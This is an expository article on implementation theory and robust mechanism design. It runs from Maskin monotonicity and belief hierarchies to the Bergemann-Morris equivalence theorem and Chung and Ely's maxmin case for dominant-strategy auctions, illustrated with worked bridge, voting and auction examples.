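# Robust and continuous implementation when the planner's model of payoffs and beliefs is inaccurate

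## Mechanisms, types and the planner's model

Implementation theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies how someone can choose on behalf of a group whose members have private information relevant to the choice and care about the outcome. It asks which decisions the chooser can bring about by writing the rules of a game and letting the members play it. Leonid Hurwicz formalized the subject in papers of 1960 and 1972, and Eric Maskin presented its best-known theorem in a 1977 working paper. Most of the classical results assume that whoever writes the rules has an accurate model of how each outcome affects the players and what they believe about one another. Robust implementation and continuous implementation are two later bodies of work on what still holds when that model is wrong.

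Suppose a town council must decide whether to build a bridge over a river, run a ferry or do nothing. The right choice depends on things the residents know and the council does not, such as how much traffic there will be and how much each of them values a crossing. The council can ask them, and it can commit in advance to how it will use the answers. An auctioneer who wants a painting to go to whoever values it most has the same problem. Economists call the council or the auctioneer the planner (some papers use "designer" or "principal").

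*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) lays out the standard setting in full. There are agents 1 to n, a set A of outcomes and a set Θ of possible states of the world. Agent i gets payoff uᵢ(a, θ) from outcome a in state θ. A social choice function f assigns to each state the outcome the planner wants there. The planner cannot apply f directly because they do not observe the state. The planner instead chooses a mechanism (M, g), which consists of a set Mᵢ of messages for each agent i and an outcome function g that assigns an outcome in A to every profile of messages. Messages can be bids, votes, quantities to trade or full descriptions of the state.

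### One table, two equilibria

Let the town have two residents, Ann and Bob, who both know whether traffic will be heavy or light. In heavy traffic the bridge is worth 2 to each of them and the ferry 1. In light traffic the values swap. Doing nothing is worth 0. The council wants the bridge when traffic is heavy and the ferry when it is light, so it asks each resident for the state. If the two reports agree, it acts on them. If they differ, it does nothing. When traffic is in fact heavy, the residents face this game:

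| | Bob reports "heavy" | Bob reports "light" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "heavy" | bridge (2, 2) | nothing (0, 0) |
| Ann reports "light" | nothing (0, 0) | ferry (1, 1) |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of messages from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In one equilibrium, both residents report "heavy" and the town gets its bridge. In another, both report "light" and the town gets a ferry, although the bridge would be better. This is an equilibrium because if Bob says "light", Ann does best to say it too. In a third, each resident says "heavy" with probability one third, and the town gets nothing with probability four ninths.

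The council's mechanism partially implements f, since in each state some equilibrium yields the outcome f prescribes. It does not fully implement f, which would require every equilibrium to do so. In this table, it is reasonable to expect Ann and Bob to coordinate on the equilibrium that yields the bridge, because both prefer it. That argument no longer works when agents disagree about which equilibrium is the good one, so the implementation literature normally requires full implementation.

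The fault here lies in the mechanism, since the council could easily implement f by asking Ann and ignoring Bob. This fault is common. For example, when three or more agents all know the state, the planner can ask each of them to report the whole state and disregard a lone dissenter. Truth-telling is then a Nash equilibrium for any f, because no single agent can change the outcome, but for the same reason every unanimous lie is also a Nash equilibrium.

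### What the planner expects the agents to do

Whether a mechanism works depends on the solution concept, the assumption about behaviour that determines which message profiles to expect. The most demanding is dominance. A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at 70 can bid 70 without considering what the others will bid. Bidding 80 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding 60 changes it only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than 70. Few rules make honesty dominant. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if voters may hold any strict ranking, a voting rule with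 at least three possible winners makes honesty dominant for every voter only if one voter, the dictator, always decides the outcome.

Nash equilibrium places weaker demands on the mechanism but stronger ones on the agents, who must predict each other correctly. It is usually justified by assuming that everyone knows the state. When agents know only their own part of the state, the corresponding notion is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's message is best on average, given that agent's beliefs about the others' private information and the strategies the others use. For example, consider a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, with two bidders who each think the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Bidding half of one's value is then an equilibrium. If each instead thinks higher values are likelier, so that the chance of the rival's value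 lying below x is (x/100)², the equilibrium bid rises to two thirds of one's value, even though the bidders' tastes are unchanged.

In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy must be best at every realisation of the others' private information, not just on average, provided the others follow their own equilibrium strategies. This proviso matters when values are interdependent, meaning that one agent's payoff depends on what another agent knows. Morris (2017), in *Informationally Robust Implementation*, uses an auction in which the good is worth an agent's own signal plus a fraction γ of everyone else's. Suppose γ is one half and two agents, Ann and Bob, are bidding for a painting. Ann's signal is 80 and Bob's is 60, so the painting is worth 110 to Ann and 100 to Bob. The higher report wins, and the winner pays 1.5 times the other's report, which is what the painting would be worth to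 the winner if both signals equalled that report. Ann reports 80, wins, pays 90 and gains 20. To beat her, Bob would have to pay 120. Neither would change their report after learning the other's signal. Honest reporting is still not a dominant strategy, because if Bob falsely reported 78, Ann would report honestly, win, and pay 117 for a painting worth 110 to her.

All these equilibrium notions assume that agents foresee one another's strategies. Rationalizability, which Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, trace to papers by Bernheim and Pearce in 1984, drops that assumption. It starts with all messages, deletes every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' messages, and repeats this with the messages that remain. In the bridge table it deletes nothing, because each report is a best reply to the same report from the other agent. All four cells remain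 possible, including the two where the town gets nothing. If the council instead follows Ann's report and fines Bob a little when his differs, "light" is never a best reply for Ann in heavy traffic, so it is deleted in the first round. Bob knows this, so "light" is no longer a best reply for him either, and it is deleted in the second round.

With private information, the procedure runs separately for each payoff type θᵢ, the part of agent i's information that affects payoffs. Following *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009), let Sᵢ⁰(θᵢ) be the whole message set Mᵢ. A message in Sᵢᵏ(θᵢ) stays in Sᵢᵏ⁺¹(θᵢ) if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' payoff types and messages. That belief can give weight to a message paired with a payoff type only if the message has survived k rounds for that type. The rationalizable messages are those that survive every round.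 Agents may hold any beliefs about the others' payoff types.

One tool serves most of these notions. The revelation principle holds that whatever a planner can achieve in an equilibrium of some mechanism, the planner can also achieve in a truthful equilibrium of a direct mechanism, where agents simply report their private information. The planner works out the message each agent would have sent in the old mechanism and applies g to those messages. An agent who could gain by lying to the new mechanism could have gained by sending a different message in the old one. Partial implementation thus comes down to incentive compatibility, the requirement that honesty pay when the others are honest. In its ex post form this says

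uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ)

for every agent i, every profile θ and every false report θ′ᵢ, where θ₋ᵢ stands for the others' payoff types. The Bayesian form asks for the same inequality only after averaging both sides over θ₋ᵢ with agent i's beliefs. Full implementation gets no such shortcut, because the direct mechanism may have untruthful equilibria as well.

### Maskin monotonicity

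Maskin found a necessary condition for full implementation in Nash equilibrium when all agents know the state. Suppose the council must now choose either the bridge or the ferry. Ann prefers the bridge by 10 when traffic is heavy and by 2 when it is light, while Bob prefers the ferry by 3 in both states. A council that maximises their total payoff wants the bridge in heavy traffic and the ferry in light traffic.

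No mechanism can give it that. Ann ranks the bridge first in both states and Bob ranks the ferry first in both, so any mechanism gives them the same game in both states. If a pair of messages is an equilibrium in heavy traffic and leads to the bridge, it is also an equilibrium in light traffic and leads to the bridge there. The same argument works in general. Suppose m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ with outcome f(θ). Then agent i cannot, by deviating from m, get any outcome that i ranks above f(θ) at θ. If f(θ) has not fallen against any alternative in any agent's ranking between θ and θ′, the same is true at θ′, so m is still an equilibrium and f(θ′) must equal f(θ). Maskin monotonicity is the requirement that f choose f(θ) at θ′ whenever f(θ) falls against no alternative in any agent's ranking between θ and θ′.

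The council can solve this problem if outcomes can include payments. Suppose one alternative is "ferry, with 5 paid to Ann". When traffic is heavy, Ann prefers the bridge, which is worth 10 to her. When traffic is light, she prefers the ferry and the 5, so the bridge ranks lower relative to this alternative than it does in heavy traffic. If both residents claim heavy traffic when it is light, Ann can gain by objecting and asking for the ferry and the money, but she has no reason to object if the claim is true. If they claim light traffic when it is heavy, the reward for objecting is "bridge, with 5 taken from Ann". Morris describes monotonicity in these terms, as requiring that every harmful lie have a whistle-blower whose reward would not tempt the same person to denounce the truth.

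With at least three agents, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. The extra condition is no veto power, which requires f to accept any outcome that all agents but one rank first. Maskin's proof uses a mechanism in which everyone announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n. If all announce the same state and the same outcome, and f accepts that outcome at that state, they get it. If exactly one agent dissents, she gets the outcome she proposes only if, at the state the others announce, she would like it no better than theirs. In all remaining cases the sum of the numbers decides whose proposal wins. Any agent who can bring about this last case can also win it by changing her number. An equilibrium outside the first case is therefore possible only if all agents, or all but one, already get a favourite outcome, and no veto power then requires f to accept that outcome. Maskin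 and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic. They are used to find the limits of what is possible.

### Payoff types and beliefs

When agents do not know the whole state, the planner's model has to include their beliefs about it. In *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) describes a type as what determines an agent's "tastes and thoughts". The tastes are the agent's payoff type θᵢ, and the thoughts are the agent's beliefs about the other agents. The state is now the profile of everyone's payoff types. In Morris's formulation, a type space consists of a set Tᵢ of types for each agent and two maps, one from each type to a payoff type and one from each type to a probability distribution over the others' types. The social choice function depends only on payoff types, so Ann's beliefs about Bob matter to the council only because they influence her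 messages.

Applied work usually takes the smallest type space available, which has exactly one type for each payoff type and beliefs that all come from one distribution. In an auction, for example, all bidders with a value of 70 then hold the same beliefs about their rivals. Some of the field's most striking results depend on this assumption. Myerson, and later Crémer and McLean, showed that a seller facing bidders with correlated values can extract the whole surplus. For each valuation, the seller offers a side bet on the rivals' reports that breaks even under the beliefs that go with that valuation and loses money under any others. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, credit Zvika Neeman with showing in 2004 that the result fails when beliefs no longer reveal valuations. They also cite Fang and Morris (2006), who let each bidder see her own value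 and a noisy signal of her rival's. First-price and second-price auctions then no longer earn the same revenue, and neither format reliably earns more.

With a richer type space, the painting can also go to the bidder who values it less. In the first-price auction, suppose Ann is sure that values are uniformly distributed, sure that Bob thinks so, and so on at every level. Bob is just as sure, at every level, that values follow the distribution that favours high values. Each plays the equilibrium of the game they believe they are in, so Ann bids half of her value and Bob bids two thirds of his. If the painting is worth 80 to Ann and 63 to Bob, she bids 40 and he wins with a bid of 42. An auctioneer whose model contains only the uniform beliefs would have predicted an efficient sale. In a second-price auction, Ann would have bid 80 and Bob 63, and Ann would have won.

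"And so on" in that example stands for the rest of an infinite list of beliefs, called the belief hierarchy. A first-order belief is about the others' payoff types, a second-order belief is about those types and the others' first-order beliefs, and the list continues without end. The hierarchy matters because, as Gossner and Veiel reason, Ann's best message depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he believes, including what he believes about her. John Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967–68), found a way to generate the whole list from a small type space. The numbers in the next table come from Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*. Each resident's value for the bridge is high or low. Ann's beliefs come in two versions, A1 and A2, and Bob's in two, B1 and B2. Each row gives the probabilities that one version assigns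 to the other resident's value and version.

| | High, version 1 | High, version 2 | Low, version 1 | Low, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ann's beliefs are A1. At the first order, she is certain that Bob's value is high. She is also certain that Bob is B1, who thinks Ann's value is equally likely to be high or low, so part of her second-order belief is that Bob gives her value even odds. B1 also assigns probability one half to Ann being A2, who thinks Bob's value is low with probability 0.7. At the third order, then, Ann is certain that Bob sees an even chance that she thinks his value is probably low, even though she is certain it is high. The four rows also determine all her higher-order beliefs.

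Harsanyi also mostly assumed that the agents' beliefs are consistent, meaning that they all come from conditioning one "basic probability distribution" on what each agent knows. Later writers call this distribution the common prior. No common prior for the table can give B1 positive probability, because B1 thinks A2 is a likely opponent while A2 rules B1 out. Whether that makes the table unreasonable is debatable. A common prior is natural if the agents started out alike and then received different signals. But Manea observes in *Bayesian Games* that there is often no such earlier stage, and each agent just has a hierarchy of beliefs when the modeller starts to study them.

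Every type space also involves assumptions of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the table it is common knowledge that Ann never puts probability 0.5 on Bob's value being high, because no version of her does. Avoiding all such assumptions requires a type space that includes every hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, constructed a formal model of all Harsanyi's hierarchies, and Brandenburger and Dekel later gave a simpler construction, which Siniscalchi explains. It starts with every conceivable hierarchy and removes the incoherent ones, such as those in which the second-order belief implies a different opinion of Bob's value from the first-order belief. It then removes the hierarchies that allow for the possibility that the other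 agent is incoherent, then those that allow for the possibility that the other agent allows for this, and so on. Each remaining hierarchy corresponds to exactly one belief about the other agent's payoff type and hierarchy, so the collection is itself a type space. It is called the universal type space, and it contains every other type space.

The universal type space is unwieldy. With two payoff types, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a distribution over payoff types and such numbers, and each higher-order belief is a distribution over payoff types and lower-order beliefs. Gossner and Veiel show that for any one finite game, a far smaller space is enough, and a finite automaton can generate it. This helps someone studying a given game more than it helps a planner who is still choosing among games.

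### Wilson's criticism

Robert Wilson complained in his 1987 chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* that game theory assumes too much common knowledge. He thought trading rules really are common knowledge, but objected that the models also treat one trader's probability assessment of another's preferences as common knowledge. He concluded: "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Bergemann and Morris find the same worry earlier, in Hurwicz's 1972 wish for mechanisms that do not depend on the distribution of agents' valuations and in Wilson's own 1985 request for "belief-free" trading rules.

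One response was to restrict attention to simple mechanisms or to strong solution concepts such as dominance. Bergemann and Morris thought this somewhat ad hoc and returned to Harsanyi's approach, in which less common knowledge means a larger type space. A planner who wants to assume less can enlarge the type space and see which mechanisms still work. Bergemann and Morris argue that if the optimal mechanism is too delicate for practical use, the planner's problem was probably misstated, and a better statement might itself produce simple mechanisms. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), they study when truthful reporting on every type space requires exactly ex post incentive compatibility. In this literature, robust implementation means implementation on every type space built on given payoff types.

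This standard is severe because it requires the planner to guard against beliefs that no actual resident holds. The argument for it is that the planner would otherwise have to guess what residents believe. According to lecture notes from Bocconi University (2014), equilibria are very sensitive to the exact specification of higher-order beliefs, and economists find it hard to specify those beliefs without being arbitrary. For example, a council can survey residents about traffic, but it would struggle to survey them about what they think their neighbours think they believe.

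### Where the planner can be wrong

The planner can be wrong about both the agents' beliefs and their payoff functions uᵢ. Errors about beliefs may be of any size or only small, and "small" requires a definition of when two belief hierarchies are close. As an example of an error about payoffs, suppose the council thinks Ann gains 10 from the bridge in heavy traffic, but she in fact gains 4. The bridge is still the right choice, 4 against Bob's 3, but Ann now prefers the ferry with 5 in cash. The reward meant to make her expose a lie therefore gives her a reason to denounce a truthful report.

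The outcome mapping g turns messages, actions or a chosen game into the final result. In the classical setting the planner cannot be wrong about g, because the planner chooses it. But a council that resolves to build a bridge may get an unfinished one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) reports Harsanyi's argument that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs. This is reasonable enough for the residents, because if Ann doubts that the bridge will ever be finished, she values the decision to build it less. It does not solve the council's problem, because the council wanted a bridge and the resolution is only worth having if one gets built.

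## Truthful reporting whatever agents believe

The side bets that let a seller extract the whole surplus depend on the seller correctly modelling what bidders believe about each other. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises when a seller who does not know the bidders' valuations can earn as much on average as one who does.

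### A bet on the other bidder

Suppose Ann and Bob each value a painting at 1 or 2, both values are equally likely, and the seller thinks the two values match with probability 0.7. The seller runs a second-price auction and settles ties with a coin toss. A bidder with value 1 gains nothing from the auction. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 if her rival's value is 1, which she expects with probability 0.3, so her expected gain is 0.3. The seller takes this back by charging 0.3 for reporting 2. A report of 1 comes with a bet that earns 0.15 if the other bidder also reports 1 and loses 0.35 otherwise. A bidder with value 1 expects 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0 from the bet. Both types now expect a gain of zero, and the seller's expected revenue rises from 1.35 to 1.65, which is the average of the higher of the two values and therefore the most the seller can extract.

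A bidder with value 2 could avoid the charge by reporting 1, but then she would have to take the bet, which she believes she would lose with probability 0.7. Her expected payoff would be 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.15) − 0.7 × 0.35 = −0.05.

If the true probability of a match is 0.6 and the bidders know it, a bidder with value 1 expects to lose 0.05 and stays out. The painting then goes unsold whenever both values are low, and revenue falls to 1.3 if a lone bidder pays 1. If the true probability is 0.8, a bidder with value 2 expects to gain 0.2 in the auction but pay 0.3 to take part, so she stays out to avoid losing 0.1. The seller left neither type any margin, so any error, however small, makes one of them expect a loss from taking part.

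The seller can avoid this problem by dropping the charge and the bet and having the higher bidder pay 1.5 when the reports differ. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, an honest bidder never loses money, and expected revenue is 1.5 whatever the probability of a match. With the charge and the bet, expected revenue could be 1.65 but could fall to 1.3.

Crémer and McLean's bets work in much more general settings, and *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) gives a compact version of the construction. Suppose type t would otherwise keep an expected gain of v(t). The seller finds a bet that costs type t nothing on average but costs every other type something, and charges anyone who reports t the amount v(t) plus a large multiple of the bet. Type t then expects to pay exactly v(t), and the bet deters the other types from reporting t. Such a bet exists unless t's belief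 is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. The closer the beliefs, the higher the stakes have to be. If the seller had thought that Ann's and Bob's values match with probability 0.51, the bet would have had to pay about 6 and cost about 6.25, for a painting worth at most 2.

How often beliefs fail to reveal valuations, as in Neeman's problem, depends on which models one regards as typical. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, point out that full extraction is typical only among common priors on type spaces of one fixed finite size. That family is not convex, since a mixture of two priors over different types has more types than either. In a convex family, a single prior with types whose beliefs do not reveal their preferences is enough to make full extraction untypical, because any mixture that gives this prior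 some weight also contains those types.

### Every type space at once

In the auction with the bet, beliefs affect only whether a bidder takes part. Bidders who take part are better off reporting honestly, whatever the other bidder reports. In other mechanisms, whether agents report honestly also depends on their beliefs. *Robust Mechanism Design* studies what a planner can achieve when neither participation nor honest reporting may depend on a particular model of beliefs. It keeps the payoff types and payoff functions fixed and varies the type space.

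Implementation here is partial, which leaves unwanted equilibria aside. On a single type space it requires, by the revelation principle, that no type gain on average by imitating another. If πᵢ(tᵢ) is the belief of type tᵢ about the others' types, the condition is

Σ πᵢ(tᵢ)[t₋ᵢ] · uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ Σ πᵢ(tᵢ)[t₋ᵢ] · uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ)

for every type tᵢ with payoff type θᵢ and every false report θ′ᵢ. The sums run over the others' types t₋ᵢ, and θ₋ᵢ stands for their payoff types. Economists call this interim implementation, because each agent knows her own type and has only beliefs about the rest. Implementation on all type spaces requires the inequality to hold on each of them. The planner may use a different mechanism for each type space, so the definition is generous. It treats the planner as someone who will learn the agents' beliefs in time to adapt the rules to them.

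Ex post incentive compatibility is always sufficient for truthful reporting, because its inequalities hold at every profile and so still hold when averaged using any beliefs πᵢ(tᵢ). The planner can therefore ask agents only for their payoff types, apply f to the reports, and use this same mechanism on every type space.

Conversely, suppose ex post incentive compatibility fails, so that when Bob's payoff type is θ_B, Ann with payoff type θ_A gains by reporting θ′_A. Take a type space with one type for each payoff type, in which every type of Ann is certain that Bob is θ_B. Ann's expected payoff is then her payoff at θ_B, so she gains by lying when her payoff type is θ_A. By the revelation principle, no mechanism implements f on this type space, so the planner cannot implement f on every type space.

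This argument uses the smallest possible type space, with a common prior that gives probability one to Bob being θ_B, and it involves no strange higher-order beliefs. Ann doesn't need to be certain about Bob, because if she strictly gains by lying when she is sure that he is θ_B, she still gains when she is nearly sure.

That proof works when f specifies the whole outcome. Often the planner cares about only part of it, such as who gets the painting, and accepts any payments that achieve it. Ex post implementation then means finding payments that make honesty best at every profile. Conceivably, there could be suitable payments for each type space but no single payment rule that works for all of them. Bergemann and Morris show that this cannot happen in what they call separable environments. In these, an outcome consists of a common part y₀ and a private part yᵢ for each agent, and agent i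 cares only about y₀ and yᵢ. The planner's goal fixes y₀ for each profile of payoff types and restricts each private part separately, if at all. A social choice function fits this description, and so does a decision with unrestricted payments.

The proof combines many payment schedules into one rule. For each possible θ_B, consider the type space in which Ann is certain that Bob's type is θ_B. By assumption some mechanism works there, and it includes a schedule of what Ann pays for each of her reports. In the combined rule, Bob's report determines which of these schedules applies to Ann, and Ann's report determines Bob's schedule in the same way. Honest reporting is then best for each agent at every profile, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible. Schedules can be combined this way because only Ann cares what Ann pays. If the budget must balance, however, someone else has to receive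 what Ann pays, and the combined schedules need not add up to zero.

The same method applies to participation. A bidder who is certain of her rival's value takes part only if she would not lose money by reporting honestly against that value. A seller who wants every bidder to take part on every type space must therefore ensure that honest bidders at least break even at every profile. The auction with the 0.35 penalty does not meet this condition.

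The 2004 version of *Robust Mechanism Design* links its theorem to Crémer and McLean's bets through the role of beliefs. With unrestricted payments, the planner can extract the agents' beliefs completely, so the only remaining difficulty is to tell apart types who have the same beliefs but different payoff types. A planner who assumes one belief for each payoff type assumes that difficulty away, but a planner who must handle all type spaces faces it at every belief.

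Ex post incentive compatibility is harder to satisfy with some payoff functions than with others. A single-item auction with one-dimensional signals can satisfy it, but when signals are multidimensional and values are interdependent, for almost all payoff functions only constant rules do.

### When the goal leaves room for beliefs

Outside separable environments, a planner can sometimes succeed on every type space without ex post incentive compatibility. Suppose the town council can build a north bridge, build a south bridge or run a ferry. The council is content with either bridge if Ann is a haulier and wants the ferry if she is not. Bob knows whether a new market will open on the north or the south side. A haulier values a bridge on the market's side at 1, a bridge on the other side at −1 and the ferry at 0. If Ann is not a haulier, she likes the ferry best. Bob prefers the north bridge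 to the south bridge wherever the market opens.

The council can ignore Bob and let Ann choose. If she is a haulier and thinks the market will open in the north with probability q, the north bridge is worth 2q − 1 to her and the south bridge 1 − 2q. One of these is at least 0, so she never does better with the ferry. The council gets an acceptable outcome whatever she believes.

No rule based on payoff types alone can match this. When Ann is a haulier, such a rule must choose the same bridge for all of Bob's types, because otherwise Bob would always give the report that leads to the north bridge. Suppose it chooses the north bridge. When the market opens in the south, Ann the haulier gets −1 and would gain by denying that she is a haulier, since the ferry is worth 0. The south bridge fails in the same way when the market opens in the north. The council's first mechanism worked because Ann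 could act on her own beliefs. The example also depends on the council refusing to choose by lot, because a coin toss between the bridges is worth 0 to a haulier wherever the market opens and would remove her reason to lie.

Requiring a balanced budget can have a similar effect even though the council's decision is fixed. Any payments that add up to zero are then acceptable, and the planner may need to vary them with the agents' beliefs. *Robust Mechanism Design* reports that the equivalence fails in some environments of this kind.

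### Private values and voting

With private values, agent i's payoff depends on the outcome and on θᵢ alone. The ex post condition then becomes

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for all θ₋ᵢ. Here θ₋ᵢ matters only through the outcome, so it makes no difference to agent i whether the others' reports are true. Honesty is best against every profile of reports, and ex post incentive compatibility is the same thing as dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. A planner with a definite social choice function who wants to implement it on every type space is therefore restricted to rules that make honesty dominant.

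Requiring truthful reporting whatever agents believe leaves few voting rules, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved. Even if the rule may use chance, the only dominant-strategy rules when voters can hold any preferences are random dictatorships, in which a lottery picks the voter who decides. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that a planner can do better, for all possible beliefs, by letting votes depend on beliefs.

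In one simple voting rule, two voters each name a favourite and may also name a compromise. If both name the same compromise, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides between the favourites. Suppose Ann ranks a, b and c in that order with payoffs 1, 0.8 and 0, and Bob ranks them in reverse. If each is sure of the other's ranking, both can name b and get 0.8, instead of the 0.5 each would expect from a coin toss. A voter who has doubts can decline to name a compromise and do exactly as well as under the coin toss, so neither voter expects to lose when voting. They may still end up worse off, because two voters who both rank a first may each name b out of a mistaken belief about the other.

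This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the planner here has no fixed function f to implement. The planner wants voters to be as well off as possible and accepts outcomes that vary with their beliefs.

### A seller who wants revenue

The equivalence theorem also gives a revenue-maximising seller no reason to use dominant strategies, because revenue is not a social choice function and the auction that earns most usually depends on the bidders' beliefs. Chung and Ely (2004) tried to supply a reason in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, a working paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2007. They found it puzzling that economists persuaded by Wilson's criticism recommended simpler auctions. A seller who is unsure about something can ask the bidders about it, so a seller who assumes less should ask more, and one who assumes nothing should ask for entire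 belief hierarchies.

Their seller trusts an estimate ν of how the bidders' values are distributed, perhaps from past auctions, but has no reliable information about their beliefs. The seller can use any auction that is incentive compatible on the universal type space, and judges each by its lowest expected revenue over all assumptions about beliefs consistent with ν, a maxmin criterion. A dominant-strategy auction has the same expected revenue under every such assumption. Using one is justified if, for every other auction, however complicated, there is at least one assumption under which that auction earns no more than the best dominant-strategy auction.

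Chung and Ely work through an example with two bidders, here again called Ann and Bob. The table shows the probability of each pair of values and the result of the best dominant-strategy auction.

| | Ann's value is 4 | Ann's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's value is 11 | 0.3; Bob buys for 11 | 0.1; Bob buys for 11 |
| Bob's value is 5 | 0.3; no sale | 0.3; Ann buys for 9 |

Expected revenue is 7.1. The seller refuses to sell when both values are low. Selling to Ann at 4 in that case would bring in 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, but Ann would then claim a value of 4 when it is 9, which would cost the seller 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

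Now suppose that each low-value bidder thinks the rival has a high value with probability 0.4, and each high-value bidder thinks so with probability 0.25. The table implies that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, so low-value bidders are mistaken and the seller should be able to win money from them. The seller could offer Ann, if she reports 4, a bet that pays her 1 when Bob's value is low and costs her 1.4 when it is high. Low-value Ann expects to gain 0.04 and accepts, while the seller expects to gain 0.2 from her. But high-value Ann expects to gain 0.4 from the same bet. Since she makes nothing from the auction, she also reports 4 and takes the bet, and the seller expects to lose 0.4 to her. Ann's value is low with probability 0.6, so the seller expects to lose 0.04 overall.

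This happens with every such bet, because 0.4 is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, weighted by the probabilities of low-value and high-value Ann. A bet that low-value Ann accepts therefore loses money for the seller if both kinds of Ann take it. Chung and Ely show that whenever low-value Ann and the seller both like a bet, high-value Ann likes it too. The seller could also try a bet that allows a sale to low-value Ann but deters high-value Ann. The two constraints imply that low-value Ann would then have to receive at least 0.5 on average, net of the price she pays for the painting. Under these beliefs, the seller can't do better than 7.1.

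The general proof assigns each value v a single belief, the average of the seller's own estimates for a bidder whose value is v or more. With these beliefs, the seller can usually arrange bets that make any allocation of the painting incentive compatible. Once the cost of these bets is included, the seller's problem is the dominant-strategy problem without the constraint that a bidder's chance of winning must not fall as her value rises. If the best dominant-strategy auction would satisfy that constraint even if it were not imposed, the two problems have the same solution.

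Chung and Ely call ν regular when this is so, and they state the condition in terms of virtual valuations. If adjacent possible values are Δ apart, bidder i's virtual valuation at the profile v is

γᵢ(v) = vᵢ − Δ · Pr(i's value is above vᵢ, and the others' are v₋ᵢ) / Pr(v).

The subtracted term is what the seller gives up to higher-value versions of the same bidder by selling to her when her value is vᵢ. The condition requires that if γᵢ is at least as large as a rival's virtual valuation, it becomes strictly larger when vᵢ rises, and that if γᵢ is at least zero, it becomes strictly positive. The condition holds if values are affiliated, a strong form of positive correlation, and the hazard rate rises with a bidder's value. In regular cases with symmetric bidders, an English auction with a suitable reserve price is the best dominant-strategy auction, which is a plausible explanation for why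 English auctions are so common.

### Limits of the maxmin defence

In irregular cases the defence is much weaker. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values are 5 and 4 with probability 1/6, 5 and 2 with probability 1/3, and 10 and 2 with probability 1/2. The best dominant-strategy auction charges Ann 10 if her value is 10 and otherwise sells to Bob for 2. When Bob's value is 4, Ann's is sure to be 5, so the seller would prefer to sell to her, but Bob would then claim a value of 2 and buy the painting for 2. Chung and Ely prove that whatever the seller believes about the bidders' beliefs, some other auction earns more, by at least a positive amount that is the same for all such beliefs. No seller who maximises expected revenue would therefore choose the dominant-strategy auction here. Chung and Ely left open whether a maxmin seller might still do so.

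Even in regular cases, the argument can fail if the bidders' beliefs must come from a common prior. If that prior matched the seller's estimate, then when Ann's value is low, her estimate of the chance that Bob's is high would have to average 0.5, but the argument requires 0.4. Chung and Ely show that no common prior works in this example, although one sometimes does when values are close to independent. This does not trouble them, because Wilson's programme is to assume less common knowledge, and a common prior is itself a strong assumption about common knowledge.

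Another weakness of the criterion is that it does not distinguish between auctions that earn the same in the worst case. Suppose a third bidder, Carol, joins, and Ann and Bob disagree about how likely she is to have a high value. The seller could arrange a bet between Ann and Bob on Carol's report and keep a small commission. The bet depends on neither Ann's nor Bob's report, and Carol has no stake in it, so nobody's bid changes. The auction with the bet never earns less than the one without it and sometimes earns more, yet a maxmin seller ranks them equally. Lecture slides by Pavan, an economist at Northwestern University, list two 2025 papers under the heading of undominated design, which excludes a mechanism if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

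### Is it too cautious?

A more basic objection is that planning for every belief, however unrealistic, worsens the outcome under realistic ones. For example, a seller who prepares for a bidder who is certain of her rival's valuation gives up revenue in all the cases that do arise.

One reply is that the results require less than the objection supposes. The equivalence theorem needs only small type spaces and beliefs close to certainty. In regular auctions, Chung and Ely's argument shows that a dominant-strategy auction is the best choice for an ordinary seller with one particular opinion about what bidders believe, so a seller need not be a pessimist to choose it. There may also be no sensible probabilities to use instead. Zhang and Zhou (2025) argue that some sources of uncertainty are impossible to quantify or too complex to form beliefs about, and that these call for mechanisms that perform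 well regardless. According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a Soviet research tradition took this approach from the start, describing unknown types by a set without probabilities and judging a rule by the result it guaranteed.

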